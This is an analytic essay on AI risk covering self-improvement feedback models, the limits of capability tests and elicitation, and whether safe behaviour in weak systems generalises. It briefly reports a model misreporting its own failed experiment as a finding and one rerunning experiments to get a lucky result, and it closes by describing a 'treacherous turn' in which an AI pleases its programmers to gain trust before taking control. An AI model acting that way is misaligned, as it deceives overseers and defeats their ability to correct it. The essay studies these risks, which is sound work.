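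The growth of language models also fits the comparison poorly. By the supplement's figures, they went from about 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, a thousandfold increase in four years. They became much more useful, but no single tripling in size produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Later models might still make such a jump, perhaps when they can remember and learn continuously as people do. Human evolution is good evidence that gradual changes in a brain can have very large effects, but it is a single case and took a very long time.

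Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI which keeps improving will eventually surpass people, whether quickly or slowly, so their main conclusion does not depend on the threshold. They argue that a possible jump is mainly a reason to act early.

### Would one project leave the rest of the world behind?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this question with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" means the sudden rise of a single AI.

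Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how innovation works. Economies grow through a vast number of small improvements, which different firms discover and others buy, copy or adapt. A company with a better tool for making tools gains an advantage but still depends on thousands of other companies for everything else. To take over, one AI project would have to improve faster than the rest of the world put together. Hanson also thought that intelligence came mostly from a large stock of detailed knowledge, which takes a long time to collect, and he admired Lenat's Cyc for that reason.

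Yudkowsky answered that all those firms rely on the same kind of human brain, so economic history is little guide to what would happen once a mind could redesign itself. He expected a few deep insights to matter more than a large amount of detail.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about what followed. Several companies build frontier models and learn from each other's work, as Hanson would have expected. But handwritten knowledge mattered much less than a general method of learning from text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

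Hanson had suggested elsewhere in 2008 that the world economy might double every week to every month in a new era of machine intelligence. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project would gain nearly all the ability, not about whether change could be fast. This makes his argument less reassuring for someone worried about testing, because people could struggle to respond to a rapid rise in ability even if many companies shared it.

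Sharing might even make the rise faster. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) used a number very similar to k to model several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose each of three laboratories has a k of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two. None could keep the process going alone, but together they have a k of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so improvements multiply as they pass from one laboratory to another.

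History offers some support for expecting gradual progress. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and in 2020 reported ten that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. It had concentrated on cases where people already suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer than its list suggests. But one of the ten was the first atomic bomb, which owed its power to a chain reaction. The rarity of sudden jumps in technology generally is less reassuring if self-improving AI is one of the exceptions.

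### Do improvements get harder to find?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed self-improvement in economic terms, asking how much more ability an AI gets back when it puts its ability into improving itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and presented it as a set of open problems.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the usual model of AI that improves itself, in which A is the efficiency of AI software. If AI can do research as well as people can, doubling A gives a company twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. However, researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, and β measures how much harder. With a fixed number of computers, A then grows at a rate proportional to A^r,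 where r = 1 + λ − β.

If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, then r = 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. If the values are swapped, r = 1.2, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. In that case, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years.

Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, so something must stop the process first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that one likely limit is the time each round of improvement takes. In the model, each doubling soon takes less time than a company needs to build and test the next system. Once companies can't shorten that time, growth can still be very fast, but it no longer accelerates towards infinity.

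Burtsev's version of k shows more clearly what a company would have to measure. It has three parts:

- *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- *χ* is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and makes its way into the next system.
- *σ* is how quickly research gets harder as ability rises.

The number is χa/σ. Suppose one step in ability could raise research productivity by 30% (a), half of that benefit reaches the next system (χ), and the same step makes further research 20% harder (σ). The result is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the effects of each improvement fade.

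Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing this number, so fast progress does not prove that self-improvement is sustaining itself. Slow progress does not rule it out either, because a process that has only just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for years.

Burtsev simulated what different values of *a* would mean. The table gives the time from 2026 to AGI, and then from AGI to superintelligence.

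| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys and picked the values of *a* for illustration, so the table is not a forecast. In the table, feedback shortens the later period much more than the earlier one. Even when *a* is 0.5 and the process never sustains itself, superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than with no feedback.

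### One attempt to estimate the number

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to use real data. They asked when AI progress would go on accelerating by itself, even if companies stopped adding people and computers. Their model follows a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI, and the AI then helps to find better algorithms. They multiplied three numbers:

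- **The return to research.** This is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.
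- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research effort, and it is the key unknown.

The product has to be greater than 1, which requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15%. This is because tripling efficiency in a year adds seven points, and seven increases of 15% roughly triple research effort. That is enough to triple efficiency again the following year without new people or computers.

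Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that each point has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. Seven such increases do not quite double research effort, so progress would slow down if companies stopped adding resources. The estimate amounts to a k of about 0.6, which means feedback could multiply the effect of other improvements by 1/(1 − k), or about 2.5. That increase is substantial but limited.

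The conclusion depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case 9% is too high.

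Even a process that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If training a model involves two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up code, and less with designing a new kind of network.

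Computing power could also limit how fast a program improves. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a human researcher still has to wait for its experiments to finish. Economists have tried to work out how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, but they don't yet have a clear answer. The limit may rise if AI earns enough money to buy many more computers, but only as fast as people can build chips and power stations.

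### What companies and researchers measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives some of the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added. Anthropic believes the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their value.

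In March the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. This is closer to the data needed for a model like Cunningham's, but it compares working with AI to working without it. To estimate k, we would need to know how much each new AI model adds to output, and whether those gains are growing or shrinking.

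In one experiment, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is real progress at a task that is part of AI research, but Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean that the company can train its own models 52 times as fast.

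A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is a good example of a low χ, because much of the discovery's value did not carry over to the next system.

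Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, and showed the models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often spot a mistake that a person had missed, but it was not yet a better researcher overall.

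However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses both in the research ideas AI produced and in how it carried them out. They also note that recent models often beat people at well-defined optimisation problems but do poorly at complicated debugging. A self-improvement loop that includes both kinds of work may go only as fast as the debugging.

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck. The arithmetic behind this is called Amdahl's law. If AI cuts the time for half of a project's work to almost nothing and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. For the project to go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up nearly all of the work.

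Together, these results are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and several of the measured abilities are improving quickly. The data do not show that the process can already sustain itself. Cunningham's estimate is below the threshold, but its uncertainty range includes values above it.

Companies could learn more by randomly assigning similar research teams to use either the newest model or the previous one, giving them equal computing power, and comparing how much each team improved the next model. Repeating this over several generations of models would show whether each gain in ability led to a larger or smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomised trials of this kind, and for data on how much computing power companies devote to AI researchers. Almost none of that data is public.

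The result would still not show at what point an AI becomes dangerous. A program could learn to break into hospitals' computers while its k was far below 1, and one with a k slightly above 1 might remain harmless for a long time. But the result would give developers some warning of how much ability the next step might add. Fermi had his reading each morning before the team added more layers, whereas a trial with research teams could take months, and by then a company may already have trained the next model.

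## Can tests show how close a system is to a dangerous ability?

Fermi used nightly readings to estimate how many more layers his pile needed. Developers who want to stop before an AI becomes dangerous would need a similar measurement that changes steadily as the danger gets closer and that they can repeat before each new step. They already have hundreds of tests for AI models, but a low score on one does not necessarily mean the danger is far away.

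### Why a score can jump while skill grows smoothly

Suppose an AI agent is trying to break into a company's network. The job takes 100 steps, and a single mistake sets off an alarm that ends the attempt. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

Suppose that each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before, starting from 10%. Five successive models would complete the break-in 0.003%, 0.6%, 8%, 28% and 53% of the time. Testers who gave each model 50 attempts would probably see only failures from the first two and about four successes from the third. The third model would seem to have gained a new ability, though its error rate had only halved, as the second model's had.

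*Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point with a score of the form xⁿ, explaining that an ability seems to appear suddenly if researchers test only a few points along such a curve.

Testers can get an earlier warning by measuring each step of a task separately. A rise in reliability from 90% to 95% per step is easy to detect, and testers can calculate how it changes the chance of completing the whole task. But they have to know the steps, and an attacker may find a route that nobody listed. The calculation also assumes that any mistake ends the attempt. If the agent learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes before the alarm goes off, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 0.003% to 37%. Testers who measured only first-try success on each step would see no change.

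### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that these abilities couldn't be predicted just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better.

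In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right. When researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to each piece of the correct answer, they saw steady improvement with model size.

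Du and colleagues disagreed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), because a smooth score may measure something other than the ability being tested. In a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right option a higher probability without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. The Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, has a similar problem. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, and neither model can tell which is right. The model that is always certain of the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while the one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, which is much better because lower scores are better.

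They found that some jumps remained even with continuous scores, and that these came when a model's loss in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also reports that Lu and colleagues instead think supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in the score need not mean a jump in the underlying skill. This helps people forecast abilities, but the harm from a network attack still depends on all-or-nothing success, because an attacker who completes 99 of 100 steps has not broken in.

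### How well can anyone forecast a jump?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two measures that came with BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. "Linearity" measures how steadily models improve with size, and "breakthroughness" measures how abruptly they improve. Both help to describe jumps in performance, but researchers can calculate them only after testing models on either side of a jump.

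OpenAI made more ambitious forecasts for GPT-4 before it finished the model, and they were mostly accurate. But its method cannot predict an ability that small models lack completely.

The work on loss suggests another method. If an ability appears at a particular loss, and developers can predict the loss of their next model, they can also predict whether it will have the ability. But someone has to train a model that reaches that loss to discover that it matters, so the method could not warn the first developer to approach a dangerous ability, only later ones. The original loss also does not measure the effects of later training on tasks, which gives recent models much of their ability.

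### Drawing out what a model can do

A test usually measures only what a model did with one set of instructions and tools in the time available, although I have so far assumed that it measures everything the model can do. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out what a trained system can do. It can raise a score a great deal without anyone building a new model.

Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one test, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic estimates that making the kernel 200 times as fast is equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work, and 300 times as fast to forty hours. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made it 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages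 its attempts. With an experimental scaffold, it made the kernel 427 times as fast. The same model was therefore just below the eight-hour mark or far above the forty-hour mark, depending on the scaffold. Its result with the standard scaffold was also lower than the 252 times reached by its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

The design of a test can affect its results in unexpected ways. Anthropic gave several models a list of crashes in the Firefox web browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. It then removed the crashes caused by the two most exploitable bugs, which should have made the task harder, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet could recognise the two best bugs but not exploit them. Once they were gone, Sonnet explored the others and had more success.

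Time and money also limit what testers can find. When outside partners tested Mythos Preview's hacking, it became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken a human expert more than ten hours. Its hacking performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the partners treated their results as a lower bound on what it could do with a larger budget.

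Further training can bring out abilities that a test missed. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester may mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" variant of the model. In September the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, although the company noted that the test appeared to be saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train it a little more on a particular task, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

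A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore shows only what testers managed to get it to do. A model that succeeds without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, and a better scaffold could reveal it a month later. Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold, which the kernel test suggests should be more than a factor of two.

Even a generous margin may not be enough when scores rise steeply. If a new tool raises an agent's reliability from 97% to 99% per step, its chance of completing the 100-step break-in rises from 5% to 37%. The developer's testers may have had a few weeks with the model, while people trying to misuse it can keep looking for better methods as long as they have access.

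Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How tests wear out

A test can give good information for a year or two and then stop. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure how well AI could repair real software. It has 500 problems from public projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes a set of hidden checks. AI companies soon began reporting their scores on it whenever they released a model.

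In February 2026 OpenAI advised everyone to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the function name "get_annotation". Others tested features that the description did not include.

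About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Scores may have slowed recently in part because models had few fair problems left to solve.

But the models' training data included some of the answers, because developers train on the same public code that the problems come from. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could repeat some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem and its solution from the problem's reference number alone.

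Bad checks make a model look weaker than it is, while memorised answers make it look stronger. OpenAI could not just adjust the scores, because it did not know how much each model had memorised. The audit took a lot of expert work, even though experts had already cleaned up the test once. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500.

Tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it may be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how this confused people comparing Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version of Mythos Preview was much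 better at developing attacks on software, but both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests.

### When equal scores hide unequal work

When a single test is no longer useful, evaluators can use an index of many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the order depends on the subject. A record 170 in mathematics helped Astra lead overall, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. An overall score is therefore least useful when people are worried about one particular ability.

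Epoch also gave models some of its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100% means the organisation could safely hand the task over. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which was still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

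One of Astra's mistakes was a failure of elicitation. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

In the November round, the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks. Astra averaged 65%, and neither model met the standard for employees.

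The results on Epoch's open-ended tasks are good evidence that two models with the same benchmark score can differ a lot at work that nobody can grade automatically. The tasks all come from one organisation, so the size of the gap may be different elsewhere. But many of the abilities that developers worry about, such as running a research programme or a long cyberattack, probably resemble these tasks more than they resemble short questions with a single right answer. Grading by hand is slow and expensive, and for most dangerous abilities it would require letting a model do the dangerous work.

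### How Anthropic judged a threshold without useful benchmarks

Anthropic faced these problems when it had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

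For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks, including the kernel test. A model that failed them clearly lacked skills it would need to automate research. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the tasks, as the models just before it had. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that a model was below the threshold, so it used other kinds of evidence for the decision.

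Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

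Eighteen people are too few to measure much, and employees may not be impartial about their company's model. But the survey's standard was much lower than the threshold, which requires replacing senior staff too. If most people close to the work think a model cannot yet do an entry-level job, it is probably not close to being able to do everyone's job.

The company's technical staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because new ideas still need computing power for large experiments. It thought that doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is comfortably below a doubling, but it depends on a still very uncertain economic estimate of how much research output matters.

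Anthropic then looked at the trend. It made its own version of Epoch's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of tests, and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. Progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the comparison began. At first sight this looks like the doubling that the threshold describes. The company gave several reasons for thinking that it was not:

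- Interviews with the people involved suggested that the gains came from human research, with little help from AI.
- The trend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview. It could not yet reflect any help that Mythos Preview would give with the next model.
- Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought.

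Outsiders cannot check the interviews, which Anthropic acknowledged were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public. It gave external reviewers more detail. It also admitted that checking only the impressive claims could bias the result, since nobody was looking for contributions that staff had underrated.

The point about timing is correct, but it also shows a weakness of the method. A developer who watches this trend will see a model's effect on research only after using the model to build its successor, so a threshold meant to warn of a feedback loop would do so one model late.

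In the end the decision was a personal judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the company's safety policy. After talking to employees and watching them work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The system card gives examples of the model's failures. In one, a user twice asked it to check the facts in a tutorial it had written and still found mistakes. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing its work, mostly repeating identical code to get a better measurement by luck.

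These examples make the conclusion believable. A researcher who did such things would need close supervision, and Anthropic had several people working full-time on faults of this kind without having solved them. Anthropic said it held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", which is a warning that the threshold may be near, but a judgement like this cannot show how many models away the threshold is.

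METR (2026), an outside non-profit that tests AI models, used some of the same kinds of evidence. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. For Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on one AI research task, another questionnaire and another interview. METR found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on work whose results are easy to check. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

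METR soon followed this with a broader assessment that drew on much more of Anthropic's internal information. This is probably the right approach, because the best remaining evidence is inside the company. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz does not accept Anthropic's judgements, and he headed his discussion of this threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

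On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses, which had always existed in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public. The US government had already published newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, that do not have these weaknesses.

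There had been a public sign that AI was getting better at finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Someone following this work could reasonably have expected stronger attacks, but could hardly have known which model would first find a weakness in cryptography that people rely on.

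Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risk do not seem to have covered the discovery. In May, Anthropic's (2026) tests of Claude Opus 4.8 under its Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and dangerous misalignment. It reported its cybersecurity tests separately. The hacking tests it had described for Mythos Preview covered finding software flaws and breaking into networks, not the mathematics of encryption.

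OpenAI's case is less clear, because it does have a threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had judged its Astra model to have reached the "critical" level, and would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Breaking encryption could help an attacker, so a broad threshold might include it. But the companies did not mention any threshold in their joint statement, and a model that is dangerous at hacking may not be able to find new flaws in mathematics.

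The discovery supports both sides of the dilemma. The researchers learned about this ability by running the models, which let them warn the government and start replacing their own encryption. If they had refused, the weaknesses would still have been there for somebody else to find. But by the time they knew about the ability, they already had a system that had it.

The companies have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether models already on sale could have found the same weaknesses with a better scaffold or more computing time.

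Testing this kind of ability is itself risky. To find out whether a model can break a real cipher, researchers have to let it try, and if it succeeds, they have the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep what their models had found secret while people changed their systems. Researchers testing whether an AI can copy itself out of a laboratory would not have that option if the AI succeeded on a real network.

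## Does safe behaviour in a weak system carry over to a stronger one?

Even if developers could measure an AI's abilities exactly, they would still have to predict how it will behave once it becomes more capable. According to premise 4 of the dilemma, tests on the weaker system may not be enough to make that prediction.

### How a good record can mislead

Suppose a hospital uses a program to shorten its waiting list. The program picks the available option that scores highest on a measure it learned in training. This measure, U, is the number of names that leave the list each week. What people actually care about, V, is the benefit to patients. At first the program can change only the operating theatre timetable, so it has the first two options below. A later version can also edit patients' records, which adds the third.

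| Option | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the timetable alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the gaps in the timetable | 50 | 50 |
| Delete 500 patients' referrals | 500 | −1,000 |

The weak program fills the gaps, which is also best for patients, while the strong program deletes the referrals. Both versions have the same goal, and neither hid anything. Testers could have watched the weak program for years without seeing it do anything wrong.

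More formally, let A be the weak system's options and B the strong system's, where B includes everything in A. Each system picks the option with the highest U. Testers can see that the option in A with the highest U also has a high V. The strong system is safe only if the same is true in B, and it won't be if a single new option has the highest U in B and a very low V.

The danger grows with the number of new options. Suppose one new option in 10,000 does serious harm and scores higher on U than every harmless option, as deleting the referrals does. If each new option independently has this chance of being harmful in this way, a system that gains n options has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of gaining at least one harmful one. That is about 1% for 100 new options, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it would be zero if U and V were the same.

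### The tanks and the smiley faces

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk. His example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one might find it easier to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

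A story about the US Army illustrates how a learning program can pick up the wrong feature. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the researchers' tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

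Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be untrue, and it almost certainly is. The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs and whether the tanks appeared in sun or cloud. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s about a real project to find tanks in aerial photographs. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and the project's reports describe a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness.

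Real cases are usually less dramatic than the legend. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a program that learned to recognise cars from one collection of photographs was 57% accurate on that collection but 36% accurate on another, because it had learned features of the collection as well as features of cars. Branwen thinks the legend exaggerates this kind of error, and would rather people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal.

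Recognising something and pursuing it as a goal are related problems, but errors are much more dangerous in the second. A program that sorts photographs only handles the ones people give it, so a smile detector that is wrong about one image in a million is very useful. But a system that makes images and gets credit for each smile detected will produce images that the detector mistakes for smiles if that is the easiest way to raise its score.

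### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky posted his draft to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and Hibbard replied on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and a smiley face would not fool them. He had also improved the design in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement or disagreement, while a separate process learned how to bring it about.

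Yudkowsky replied the next day that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody ever tells it that they do not count. Once it can, the teacher's frowns come too late, because a vast number of smiley faces outweigh them. In a later message he added that the 2004 design had the same flaw, since tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" could replace human agreement.

He also separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one: telling a smiley face from a human face, and deciding whether an image should count as a smile. Any computer can do the first, because the two images contain different data. The second can't be settled from the image alone. It depends on the rule the AI has learned, and many rules fit the same examples.

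Suppose objects differ in ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible objects. If an AI perfectly learns a teacher's labels for 1,000 of them, the other 24 could each still be labelled either way, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, fit the teacher's labels. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a similar calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on each side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to sort them into two groups. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others, determines which rule it adopts.

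Hibbard gave his best reply in his last message, on 15 June. He argued that people face the same problem and still agree about nearly all classifications, which is how they understand each other. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would therefore learn to classify as they do, and people agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because its AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't recognise a face.

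Hibbard was right about what machines could learn. Today's language models can distinguish a smiley face from a happy person, though nobody labelled every strange case for them. Their inductive bias and an enormous amount of human writing evidently give them many of the concepts people have. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly any of the 17 million rules is as likely as any other.

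The contradiction he saw was never there, though, because a system can understand V perfectly and still choose its actions by U. Similarly, a student who copies an essay knows that the teacher wanted an original one. Testers who only ask a system to classify examples will not learn whether training makes it act on its understanding of what people want. In December 2008, Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* listed among his basic positions the claim that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the right values.

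### The treacherous turn

The hospital program never pretends, but a reader's comment under *Magical Categories* explains why a more intelligent system might. A system that wants as many smiles as possible gains very little from making a few programmers smile, compared with the smiles it could produce after taking control. Once it can work this out, it pleases them mainly to gain their trust.

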